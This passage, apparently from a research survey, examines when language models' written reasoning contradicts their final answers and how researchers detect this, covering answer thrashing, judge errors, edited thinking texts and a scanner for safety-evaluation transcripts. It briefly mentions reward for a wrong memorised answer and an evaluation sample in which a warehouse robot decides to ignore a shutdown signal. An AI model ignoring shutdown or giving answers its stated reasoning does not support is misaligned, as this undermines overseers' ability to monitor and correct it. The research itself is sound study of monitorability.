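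Some of the contradictions may be due to chance. If a model samples its answer and the right letter has a probability of 0.82, it will choose a different letter 18% of the time. The researchers selected the replies with wrong answers, so they would have collected these draws. When they repeated the measurement using the words the model itself had written just before its answer, the right letter was still the most probable in 86% of cases. If those words included everything between the thinking text and the answer, only a random draw could have produced a different letter in those cases. Repeating the question without an objection would show how often the answer changes by chance.

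### A memorized value that keeps returning

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports Anthropic's tests of its model. It describes a behavior during training that Anthropic calls answer thrashing, in which the model goes back and forth between two answers.

The card's example is a geometry problem about the area of a triangle. The model reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but kept writing 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", tried to correct the mistake, and then wrote 48 again. Eventually it wrote that it would type 48 in its response because its fingers were "possessed". In the visible reply, the model multiplied both sides by −2, correctly obtained 24, and on the next line gave the area as 48 cm².

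The model's derivation was correct, but its final answer of 48 was wrong. According to Anthropic, the training data had the wrong answer for this problem, so the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels, and it examined the model's internals for evidence that the wrong label was the cause here.

One method, an attribution graph, estimates which internal features contributed to an output. It traced the answer back to a feature that makes the model say "48", which was already active while the model was reading the problem. The other method, an activation oracle, is a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. Its description of the activity at one token of the problem included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". So the wrong answer was available before the model had written any explanation. This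 case has the most direct evidence of a cause in this section, though it comes from a single transcript.

Anthropic estimated in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of that model's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. That implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6. The 0.5% figure in the Opus 4.6 card is how often a feature linked to panic was active in training, including in many cases without thrashing.

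The Mythos Preview card also reports thrashing with variable names in code, not just with answers, so a wrong label can't always be responsible. Anthropic now thinks that any memorized sequence may cause it. In most cases the model recovered and gave the right output in its visible reply, so most thrashing doesn't end in a contradiction. Occasionally the model gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list. Anthropic does not expect thrashing to occur at a noticeable rate in ordinary use.

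Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes something similar but probably different. During training, the model repeatedly announced a final decision and then reconsidered it. In the card's example, it kept changing its decision about which local network addresses a piece of code should accept, whereas the model in the triangle example had settled on one number but wrote another. The behavior became less common by the end of training, although Anthropic had not penalized it. Neither this card nor the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a section titled "answer thrashing", though both have one on the model's behavior during training.

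A memorized answer can also be right when the explanation is wrong. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies solutions that jump to the correct answer after a derivation that doesn't support it. When a model had to answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most probable candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the dataset. With 64 candidates, some could match by chance, but they varied with the problem instead of clustering around small whole numbers, so the model seems to have done more than guess.

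### A correct calculation, then a different action

An explanation can also support one action while the model takes another. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about choosing under uncertainty. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a set of buttons. Each button gives a random reward around an average that the model doesn't know, so the model has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

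The researchers told Gemma2 27B to use an algorithm called Upper Confidence Bound, or UCB. It gives each button a score:

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times the model has pressed that button. The second term is larger for buttons the model has pressed less often, and the score is infinite for a button it has never pressed. The algorithm always picks the button with the highest score, so it tries every button before repeating any.

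Gemma had to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and then act on them. The researchers ran 64 games of 50 presses. They counted an explanation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the numbers were off, and 87% of the explanations were correct. After a correct explanation, the model chose the button with the highest score only 21% of the time, and made the greedy choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried, 58% of the time. The paper also gives figures of 89% for correct explanations and 64% for greedy choices, but greedy choices are far more common in both sets of figures.

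So the calculation was usually right and the action was usually wrong. In the published example, however, the explanation contradicts itself, and the action matches its stated conclusion. Gemma had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It calculated scores of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and correctly wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores and that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest score, despite the infinite scores it had just given the other buttons, and pressed green. After choosing, it added that green's score was high enough to justify another press, which is not how the algorithm works.

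The published rates don't separate errors like this from cases where the explanation names an untried button but the model presses a different one. The scoring may also make the explanations look better than they are, because while some buttons remain untried, a model can get the highest score right just by knowing that an untried button's score is infinite.

Other experiments in the paper suggest that the cause is a preference for buttons that have already given high rewards. With ten buttons, Gemma2 27B tried only about a quarter of them when it acted without reasoning and about 65% when it reasoned first, so reasoning reduced the preference but did not remove it. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the UCB algorithm, so it could choose well among buttons it had tried and its main difficulty was with untried ones. Copying the most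 frequent action in the history doesn't explain the result, because the 27B model chose that action only 14% of the time when one action appeared repeatedly, compared with 96% for the smallest Gemma2 model.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same term as Schmied and colleagues, the "knowing-doing gap", for a model that can write down a correct algorithm but can't carry it out. It recommends running the algorithm in an external program. In the published example, a program that chose the highest score would have pressed an untried button.

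### Contradictions that come from the measurement

Some apparent contradictions come from how researchers record the explanation or the answer. An early version of the Novel Operator Test limited each response to 256 tokens. GPT-4o's responses averaged 187 tokens for XOR and 357 for ZENT, an invented name, so many of the ZENT responses stopped before the answer. As a result, GPT-4o scored 98% on XOR and 44% on ZENT at depth 5, which made it look as if the invented name had harmed its reasoning. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, its ZENT score rose to 100%.

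If a response is cut off at the token limit, a program that takes its last "True" or "False" will record an intermediate result as the answer. The explanation would be correct up to the cutoff, and the contradiction would come only from how the answer was recorded. Rerunning the problem with a higher limit is a simple way to test for this. Truncation is unlikely to have caused Claude's 31 errors at depth 7, where responses averaged about 348 tokens and the limit was 4,096.

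Some wrong answers in the test had no explanation to contradict. The standard prompt asked for only "True" or "False", and GPT-4o answered every XOR problem at depth 2 with a single token, getting 62% right. In a separate test on TARN at the same depth, asking GPT-4o to show its reasoning raised its accuracy from 33% to 100%.

The program that reads the model's choice can also introduce errors. Schmied and colleagues had models write their choice as "ACTION=" followed by a button. The program took the last match in the response, and if it found no valid action, it chose one at random. With ten buttons, a random choice would differ from the one the model had calculated nine times out of ten, so a model that calculated correctly but made a formatting mistake would usually appear not to have acted on its calculation. For the UCB test, the researchers raised the response limit from 256 tokens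 to 2,048, which made truncated responses less likely. Random choices also can't easily explain why the model so often picked the best button it had already tried.

On multiple-choice questions, a model may reach the right option but write the wrong letter. Li and colleagues tested for this by removing the options and asking for short written answers. The reasoning was still right in 55.1% of the cases where the answer turned wrong, so mistaken letters can't account for the contradictions. The reply in the tonsil example also gave the text of option D, not just its letter.

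The judge that reads the explanation can be wrong too. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check 100 replies that their first judge had labeled as contradictions. It found the same conclusion as the first judge in 86, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different one in 1. But both judges read the same text, which the researchers had cut to 6,000 characters. If they kept the beginning, neither judge would have seen any later change in the conclusion. Such a change is unlikely in most of the replies, because the answer probabilities, which the model assigned after its thinking text had ended, still favored the right letter in 84% of cases.

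## Detecting contradictions by reading explanation and answer

The simplest way to find contradictions is to read the model's explanation and answer together. Researchers can do this with transcripts they already have, without access to the model. Reading can show whether an explanation and an answer agree, but not whether one produced the other. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of 7,186 problems, evaluates the two separately. It calls agreement "stance consistency" and tests for "causal influence" by altering the explanation.

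### Extracting two answers and comparing them

A judge extracts the stated conclusion from the explanation, extracts the final answer, and decides whether they mean the same thing. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 do all three steps. It labeled a response "Yes" if the two matched, "No" if they differed, and "None" if the explanation or the answer contained nothing to extract.

Researchers then have to decide what to do with the "None" cases. Cao and colleagues count them as inconsistent. Li and colleagues, whose judge returns "N" when the thinking text reaches no clear conclusion, leave such replies out of their four groups. The choice can change which model looks better, as in this example with invented numbers:

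| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and answer match | 900 | 930 |
| Conclusion and answer differ | 40 | 60 |
| Nothing to extract | 60 | 10 |
| Rate if "None" counts as inconsistent | 100/1,000 = 10.0% | 70/1,000 = 7.0% |
| Rate without the "None" cases | 40/940 = 4.3% | 60/990 = 6.1% |

Model A contradicts itself less often, but it looks worse under the first rule because it more often fails to reach a conclusion. If a paper publishes all three counts, readers can work out either rate.

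The final answer can also be hard to extract. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, applied five extraction rules to responses from five reasoning models on MMLU. One rule looked for phrases such as "answer is X", and another took the last standalone capital letter. The ranking of the models changed with the rule. In one response, a rule missed the final answer because of its mathematical formatting and took an answer from the thinking text instead. A contradiction check that used this rule would compare the explanation with itself and find agreement. Depending on the model, 2.8% to 6.8% of responses never finished their thinking text.

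Jo and colleagues propose a different method, in which the model, with thinking switched off, reads the question and its own earlier output and then continues from "Answer:". Measured accuracy was 1.2 to 5.0 points higher than with the best rule for each model. However, the method is risky for finding contradictions, because the model writes a new answer after reading its explanation, and that answer may follow the explanation even if the original did not.

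*TrAC* uses this difference as a test. It adds "The final answer is" to the finished explanation and compares the model's new answer with the original. In the earlier algebra example, the explanation correctly derives 10, but the model returns the intermediate value 8. The new answer is 10, and the mismatch exposes the mistake. The model's confidence in 8 might not expose it, because 8 already appears in the explanation and can have a high probability.

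A model asked to work out an answer from an explanation may correct a mistake in the explanation instead of following it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) addresses this problem in explanations generated to match students' wrong answers in mathematics. It hides the answer, tells a model to continue the student's logic without correcting it, and separately counts the cases where the model gives the right answer anyway.

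Such repairs can wrongly raise or lower the measured contradiction rate. A reader that repairs a wrong explanation will report a false contradiction if the answer agrees with the original explanation, and will miss a real contradiction if the answer is right. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by showing their judge the thinking text and the possible answer letters, but not the question or the right answer.

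### Rules, people and models as judges

Simple rules can detect contradictions when the explanation and the answer both have a fixed form, as in the true-or-false problems of the Novel Operator Test. For freer text, Ye and Durrett labeled explanations by hand. But people don't always agree on which answer an explanation supports. For *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) had two annotators read explanations with the final answer removed and choose the option each explanation supported. The annotators made the same choice 80% of the time and agreed about 70% of the time on whether the reasoning was coherent.

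A language model can judge far more responses than people can, but its verdicts depend on its prompt. *SAIL-RL* (2025) instructs its judge to ignore whether the reasoning is correct, so thinking text containing 1 + 1 = 3 is consistent with an answer of 3. The judge must also mark an answer as inconsistent if it introduces numbers or entities missing from the thinking text. This is stricter than checking for contradictions, since an answer can add something without contradicting the thinking text.

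A judge's recall is the share of real contradictions that it finds, and its precision is the share of its reported contradictions that are real. *AutoRubric* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 judgments, in which recall was above 85% and precision was above 90%. A small entailment classifier takes less compute to run. It treats the explanation as the first sentence in an inference problem and the answer as the second. The one that Cao and colleagues trained agreed with GPT-5's labels 87% of the time overall and 81% of the time on mathematics.

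These figures can look better than they are when contradictions are rare. If r is the true rate of contradictions, s the judge's recall, and f the share of consistent responses that it wrongly reports, then

reported rate = r·s + (1 − r)·f

Suppose that 3% of responses contain contradictions, and that the judge flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the consistent responses. The reported rate is 2.7% + 4.85%, or about 7.6%, which is more than twice the true rate. Only about 36% of the flagged responses contain contradictions. Precision measured on a test set with many contradictions is therefore a poor estimate of precision on ordinary transcripts.

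The choice of judge can also change how models rank. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested classifiers that decide whether an explanation acknowledges a hint in the prompt. This task concerns faithfulness, but it requires the same kind of judgment about a text. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one classifier and seventh under another. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three methods gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same 10,276 cases.

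### Self-Contradictory Reasoning and its mixed definition

An early attempt to classify contradictions shows how easily they become confused with errors. Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, studied short questions, many of them about which person a pronoun refers to. They defined three types of self-contradictory reasoning:

- Type 1: every step of the reasoning is correct, but the answer is wrong.
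- Type 2: at least one step is wrong, but the answer is correct.
- Type 3: two steps contradict each other.

The first two types depend on whether the reasoning and the answer are correct, not on whether they agree. In the paper's example of Type 2, an analyst runs into an attendant "who kept raising his voice", and the task is to identify whom "his" refers to. The model's reasoning is that "his" indicates a male person and must therefore refer to the attendant, and its answer is "the attendant". The reasoning is poor, but its conclusion matches the answer.

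Type 1 is closer to a contradiction, but it also includes incomplete explanations. For example, a model can correctly restate the sentence, never say whom the pronoun refers to, and then guess wrong. The definition also leaves out some real contradictions. If an explanation reaches the right conclusion despite one false step, and the model then gives a wrong answer, the response counts as wrong reasoning with a wrong answer.

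The paper's larger analysis shows how much this affects the rates. On 353 questions that go against gender stereotypes, it classified 129 of GPT-3.5's responses as self-contradictory. About 72% of these were Type 2, mostly because the reasoning assumed its own conclusion. On 353 questions that fit the stereotypes, it classified 196 responses as self-contradictory. About 97% of these were Type 2, so few can be contradictions between an explanation and an answer. The model answered before explaining, so the explanations could not have influenced the answers.

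Liu and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4 could find the self-contradictory responses. They report F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. On the questions that go against stereotypes, GPT-4 scored 52.2% when it checked for specific kinds of bad reasoning, while four student volunteers averaged 66.7% on a sample of the same questions. A simpler method, which removed the conclusion from the explanation, had the model answer again and checked whether the answer changed, scored 20.8%.

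The simpler method did badly partly because an explanation that assumes its conclusion usually leads back to the same answer, so the method correctly detects no disagreement. Nearly half of the self-contradictory cases from another model, Mistral 7B, were Type 1. On that model's responses, the simpler method scored 58.4% and the category-based method scored 54.3%.

### A scanner for safety evaluations

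*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) avoids this mixture. Its scanner checks transcripts of safety evaluations, which test models for behavior such as deception or resistance to shutdown. These tasks often have no single right answer, so the scanner does not check correctness. It counts a response as consistent if a reader can follow a line of thought from the reasoning to the answer, even if the response expresses uncertainty or considers several options before choosing one.

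The scanner is a prompt for a language model, Claude Opus 4.6. It first sets aside transcripts with no answer, then goes through six kinds of inconsistency in order and assigns the first that fits. Santano tested it on 60 labeled transcripts:

| Subtype | What is wrong | Transcripts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text does not engage with the question | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
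| Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues for incompatible conclusions | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent and builds toward nothing | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning reversal | The reasoning concludes one thing and the answer another | 7 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores specific points in the reasoning | 7 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

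Of the other transcripts, 15 were consistent, 5 were borderline, and the question did not apply to 8. Overall precision was 0.96 and recall 0.71. The scanner missed all five cases of internally contradictory reasoning, even though it checks for that problem near the start. Santano suggests that the boundary between coherent and contradictory reasoning is blurred, or that the examples were too subtle.

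Only reasoning reversal fits the definition of contradiction used so far. The other subtypes describe explanations that contradict themselves, give little support to the answer, or are hardly explanations.

The benchmark is also small and partly artificial. DeepSeek V4 Pro generated the transcripts on one evaluation, and Santano edited some of them to introduce inconsistencies. In one, a warehouse robot decides to ignore a shutdown signal and keep sorting packages, but Santano replaced its answer with "I must shut down now." Natural contradictions may be less obvious. Santano also made many attempts to improve the scanner with Claude Haiku 4.5 and then used the benchmark to choose between scanner models, so the scores may be somewhat better than on new transcripts. Haiku reached a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.63, while DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 0.92 and 0.39 and often failed to format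 its output correctly.

Santano then ran the scanner on transcripts from three models. The share of inconsistent responses ranged from 0% to 26%, depending on the model and the evaluation. On MORU, a set of open-ended moral questions, it was 0.9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's development a text comes from, it was 15%, 26% and 7% respectively. The 0% figures are for the Agentic Misalignment evaluation, which had only one sample, so they are very weak evidence of how often models contradict themselves in that setting.

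The 26% for Gemini has a different problem, which is that Google provides only a summary of Gemini's thinking text. Most of the inconsistencies reported for this model and evaluation were perfunctory reasoning, and a summary can make detailed reasoning look thin. It can also leave out the last change in the reasoning. In one example, the summary first favors training data as the source of a piece of code, then concludes that the question looks like an evaluation, but Gemini's answer is training data. The answer may really contradict the reasoning, or the full thinking text may have returned to training data. Santano also tried GPT-5.4, but the results leave it out because the settings produced no visible reasoning.

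Two other published examples are not contradictions. In one, DeepSeek's reasoning field is empty, and the scanner reports absent reasoning. In the other, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning is about whether to recommend faster drilling that could kill organisms. It includes the option of offering some general guidance but ends with a decision to give "a brief refusal". The answer follows that decision, but the scanner reports abandonment because the answer contains no general guidance.

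Perfunctory and absent reasoning were the most common subtypes overall. Santano suggests that models treat reasoning as a formality when the answer is a single letter. Missing or summarized thinking text could produce the same pattern, so the figures probably overstate how often these models contradict their conclusions.

### Explanations in six languages

Ovalle and colleagues measured how often models' explanations fail to support their answers in different languages. They gave six models multiple-choice questions, mostly about history, geography and other factual subjects, and used Command R+ to translate the non-English responses into English. They then removed the final answer from each response and had Llama 4 Scout choose the option that the remaining text supported, or "unknown" if the text was inconclusive. A response counted as inconsistent if Llama 4 Scout chose "unknown" or a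 different option from the model's answer.

The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six models:

| Language | All responses | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9–3.1% | 0.6–2.0% | 3.4–12.9% |
| Spanish | 1.7–4.2% | 0.7–2.4% | 8.1–17.1% |
| Ukrainian | 2.3–4.9% | 0.7–1.9% | 9.0–20.6% |
| Arabic | 3.2–6.1% | 0.9–2.1% | 13.3–21.8% |
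| Hindi | 3.2–8.0% | 1.0–2.7% | 11.6–27.0% |
| Korean | 8.5–13.3% | 6.3–8.9% | 18.0–28.1% |

Ovalle and colleagues emphasize the difference between scripts. Depending on the model, the average rate in the four languages with non-Latin scripts was about 1.9 to 3.2 times the average for English and Spanish. Korean accounts for much of this difference, and without it the ratio falls to between 1.6 and 2.2. When the answers were right, Ukrainian, Arabic and Hindi had rates close to those of Spanish.

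Translation may explain part of the difference, since the English responses didn't need it. A Spanish speaker checked 30 translated responses and found errors in two, but the paper reports no such check for Korean. A translation error that changes or blurs the conclusion would look like a failure in the original explanation.

Turning thinking on lowered the rate in every language except Ukrainian, where it hardly changed. Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 2.2% to 0.9% in English and from 9.8% to 8.5% in Korean.

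The judge also made mistakes. It chose the same option as the two human annotators in only 15 of the 24 cases where they agreed with each other. In a published example about where population growth has been fastest, the explanation rejects option A because Africa does not have the lowest economic growth, and favors option D, which says that Africa's growth is steady, but the judge chose A. It could see the question and the options, so it may have used its own knowledge despite an instruction not to.

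If it often did so, it would report too many inconsistencies when the answer was wrong and too few when it was right. That could account for part of the large gap between the last two columns. The paper also offers a simpler reason, which it favors: a model that doesn't know the answer may write an inconclusive explanation and then guess. In the explanation for one Korean response, the model wrote that the figure could be 40% or 55% and that more data was needed.

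### Predicting the answer from the explanation

Ovalle and colleagues' judge tries to work out an answer from an explanation. In 2020, Hase and colleagues used a similar test for the broader purpose of measuring how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answer, which they call simulatability.

A reader's accuracy alone is a poor measure, for two reasons. The reader may be able to predict the answer from the question without any explanation, or the explanation may leak it. Hase and colleagues therefore had a T5 model predict each answer three times: from the question, from the explanation, and from both. If it succeeded with the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated the average benefit separately for leaking and nonleaking explanations:

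LASₖ = average over group k of (1[a | q, r] − 1[a | q])

LAS = ½ · (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Here 1[a | q, r] is 1 if the reader predicts the model's answer from the question and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. 1[a | q] is defined the same way, except that the reader sees only the question. Group 0 contains the nonleaking explanations and group 1 the leaking ones. LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability.

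Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the reader's accuracy by 10 points, while the other 10 don't leak it and lower accuracy by 20 points. The ordinary average is a gain of 7 points. LAS, which weights the two groups equally, is −5 points.

The adjustment made a large difference in practice. The table gives the reader's accuracy with both question and explanation, followed by LAS in percentage points:

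| Explanations | Inference: accuracy | Inference: LAS | Common sense: accuracy | Common sense: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Two models, explanation first | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| One explanation for each candidate answer | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| Shared network, explanation without the answer | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |
| Shared network, explanation after the answer | 100.0% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |

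The reader was right 93.7% of the time with explanations from the shared network that never saw its own answer. But the nonleaking explanations tended to mislead the reader, which produced the score of −15.8. That network wrote its explanation and answer separately, so nothing in its input tied one to the other. Explanations written for a particular answer helped the reader more. This fits Ye and Durrett's finding that, on the synthetic questions, explanations agreed with the answers more often when the model answered first.

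Equal weighting also makes the score sensitive to a few examples. Only about 3% of the human explanations for the inference task don't leak, yet they determine half of the score. The automated reader is imperfect too. When three of the researchers judged 600 examples themselves, their judgments about leakage matched the automated reader's 78% of the time. Their scores for individual examples had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the automated reader's.

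Leakage helps with detecting contradictions because an explanation with a clearly stated conclusion is the easiest to compare with the answer. Removing the leaked conclusion removes part of the evidence. LAS is better suited to measuring whether an explanation gives the reader any information beyond the answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use a related measure called sufficiency of reasoning. They delete exact copies of the answer from the explanation, then have GPT-4o mini use the explanation to predict the answer with and without the question. The score is 1 if the two predictions match, even if both differ from the model's answer. The measure is therefore better at finding vague explanations than contradictory ones.

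A good explanation may also help predict how a model will answer other questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this with 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage. GPT-5 mini saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, with or without an explanation of the first. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exact predictions, across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

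| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that most affected the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Short justification, written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The word that most affected the answer | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The step-by-step explanations helped most, but the order of explanation and answer may not be the reason. The model was told to keep its justifications concise but to reason step by step in the other explanations, so the two kinds also differed in how much detail they contained.

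Some of the gain may also come from explanations that give away the answer to the second question. In one example, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the explanation already says that the passage does not mention such an office, so GPT-5 mini correctly predicts that the model will decline to answer. The main results don't separate such cases from the rest.

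Hong and Roth also used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised exact predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Only about a quarter of the gain was therefore specific to Llama 3. The rest came from information about the passage and the questions, which would help predict any competent model's answers.

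## Testing whether the answer depends on the explanation

An answer can agree with an explanation that had no effect on it. To test whether the answer depends on the explanation, researchers can edit the explanation or change the question and see whether the answer changes. They can also track the model's internal activity while it writes.

### Cutting and corrupting explanations

The simplest edit is to cut the explanation short and have the model answer from what remains, as Lanham and colleagues did after each sentence. If the later sentences don't change the answer, they are probably post-hoc, meaning the model wrote them after the conclusion was settled. Lanham and colleagues add that a post-hoc explanation can still be faithful. A model may recall a fact immediately and then accurately write that it relied on that fact. An explanation that changes the answer can also be unfaithful,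 for example if the model uses the extra tokens for computation that the words don't describe.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence for this distinction. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without an explanation when they already strongly favored one answer, but their explanations were more often unfaithful when they had only a weak preference. The share of unchanged answers is therefore a poor measure of unfaithfulness.

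Researchers can also put an error into one step of the explanation. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a shopper has 5 apples and buys 3 more, but the edited step has her buying 7, for a total of 12. The model can ignore the edit and continue with 8, point out that the problem says 3 and return to 8, or continue with 12. Only the third response changes the answer, so researchers who record only final answers can't distinguish bypass, where the model ignores the step, from a case where it reads the step and checks it against the question.

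Reasoning models often recover from such edits. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of change to thinking text in mathematics, science and logic. The models usually still reached the right answer, though larger models did so more reliably and early changes did more damage. Expressions of doubt seemed to help the models recover, but irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the thinking text more than 200% longer. Paraphrasing the thinking text reduced these expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy. The answer can therefore depend on the wording of the thinking text as well as its content.

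The result of a corruption test also depends on its baseline. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), a model writes the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserts an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model finishes the solution. The paper divides the model's success rate by its success rate without the error, so problems it would have failed anyway don't count as failures to recover. In one test in *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), the correct equation stays in place, but added text says that the problem's author believes a different, incorrect one. A wrong answer on this test shows that the model relied on one part of the text over another, not that it ignored the text.

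### Rewriting the conclusion of the thinking text

Xiong and colleagues most directly tested whether a model's answer follows from its thinking text. They took finished thinking texts, changed the conclusion to a wrong option, and had models answer after the edited text.

The test used 198 questions from GPQA and 88 questions about world facts from MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B generated the thinking texts, and six other models received them as input. Three of those six, R1-32B, OR1 and QwQ, have 32 billion parameters and share the base model Qwen2.5. R1-32B was trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. OR1 is R1-32B after further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. QwQ was also trained with reinforcement learning.

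The researchers made two kinds of edit. One was a bare conclusion, two sentences at the end saying that, after considering everything, a particular wrong option was the best answer. The other was an argued conclusion, for which GPT-4o mini wrote a short passage that continued the reasoning in the same style and led to the wrong option.

Each model then answered in two ways. In immediate answering, it gave its answer right after the thinking text. In standard answering, it could first write a further explanation. In the notation introduced earlier, x is the prompt, G is the further explanation, and M gives the model's answer. T′ is the edited thinking text, and ∅ means that G is empty. The two measures are averages over all questions:

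draft reliance = average of 1[M(x, T′, G) = M(x, T′, ∅)]

draft-answer consistency = average of 1[M(x, T′) = conclusion of T′]

Draft reliance is how often the two ways of answering give the same result. Draft-answer consistency is how often the final answer matches the edited conclusion.

One example fails on both measures. The question asked for a percentage of people in Tunisia, and the edited thinking text ended with option B, 39%, as the answer. QwQ chose B when it answered immediately, but when it could write more first, it cited a survey, wrote that 39% did not fit the data for Tunisia, and chose A, 24%.

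The table gives results on GPQA for four of the six models, in percent. The first five columns of figures are draft-answer consistency.

| Model | Bare, immediate | Bare, standard | Argued, immediate | Argued, standard | Average | Draft reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 76.8 | 23.1 | 39.1 | 19.7 | 39.7 | 48.7 |
| R1-32B | 40.5 | 17.4 | 62.6 | 42.8 | 40.8 | 67.1 |
| OR1 | 23.6 | 14.5 | 53.6 | 28.1 | 29.9 | 66.8 |
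| QwQ | 11.7 | 17.3 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 19.5 | 83.8 |

The name "draft reliance" is somewhat misleading, because a model that answered from the question without using its thinking text would score 100% as long as writing more never changed its answer. QwQ has the highest draft reliance and the lowest consistency, so its answers were stable but usually differed from the ones its thinking text ended on.

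For the other models, writing more before answering changed many answers and made them less likely to match the edited conclusion. A model can therefore do new reasoning after its thinking text ends. This could also explain some of the contradictions in the dialogues with a persistent user, where the right answer was still the most probable when the thinking text ended. QwQ and OR1 wrote about 1,100 tokens on average in the answer stage, and R1-32B wrote about 315. New reasoning can't explain all of QwQ's results, though, because QwQ's answers usually didn't match the edited conclusion even when it answered immediately.

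OR1 followed the edited conclusion less often than R1-32B, the model it was made from. Its rate was 11 percentage points lower on GPQA and 32 points lower on the MMLU questions (49.6% versus 81.8%). The additional reinforcement learning probably caused the drop, but this is only one pair of models.

A low consistency rate isn't necessarily a fault. The edited text still contains the original reasoning, with only a short new conclusion at the end. A model that gives the answer supported by the rest of the text has arguably made better use of its explanation than one that copies the last line. Xiong and colleagues accept that ignoring a wrong conclusion can improve accuracy. They are more interested in whether someone monitoring the thinking text can predict what the model will do, and for that purpose low consistency is a problem whatever its cause. But low consistency is weak evidence of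 bypass, because the measure doesn't separate answers based on the earlier reasoning from answers based on the question alone.

The paper's other experiment partly avoids this objection because it gives models credit for rejecting a bad edit. The researchers inserted a misleading step into the thinking text, such as a list of the answer options with the letters shifted, and had the model continue thinking. They counted the result as faithful if the model either explicitly rejected the step and kept its original conclusion, or accepted the step and changed its conclusion to match. On GPQA, the three 32-billion-parameter models scored nearly the same, at 57.8% (R1-32B), 55.9% (OR1) and 58.1% (QwQ). QwQ's low consistency may therefore mostly reflect a tendency to overrule conclusions that don't fit the reasoning.

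Even under this more generous rule, the models failed more than 40% of the time. In one case, QwQ's thinking text listed the shifted options, but it then returned to the original letters without comment. Models followed an inserted step more often when it began with "Wait" and was presented as a reliable outside correction. With shifted letters, this wording raised R1-32B's score from 46.4% to 62.9%.

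### Wrong results that models copy

In other experiments, models accept planted results too easily. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, and it correctly got 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit of the product in its thinking text, from 388 to 389 million, and gave the altered text back with the question as the model's "previous thought". The model worked through the multiplication again. In its last step, it had to add 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180, which gives the right product, but it wrote the altered number as the sum.

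To measure how often this happens, Cui and colleagues define a compromising rate:

r = D / (2D − C)

Here D is the number of digits they changed and C is the number of those changed digits that the model copied. When they change one digit, r is 1 if the model copies it and 0.5 if it doesn't. The share of problems in which the model copied the changed digit is therefore twice the average r, minus 1.

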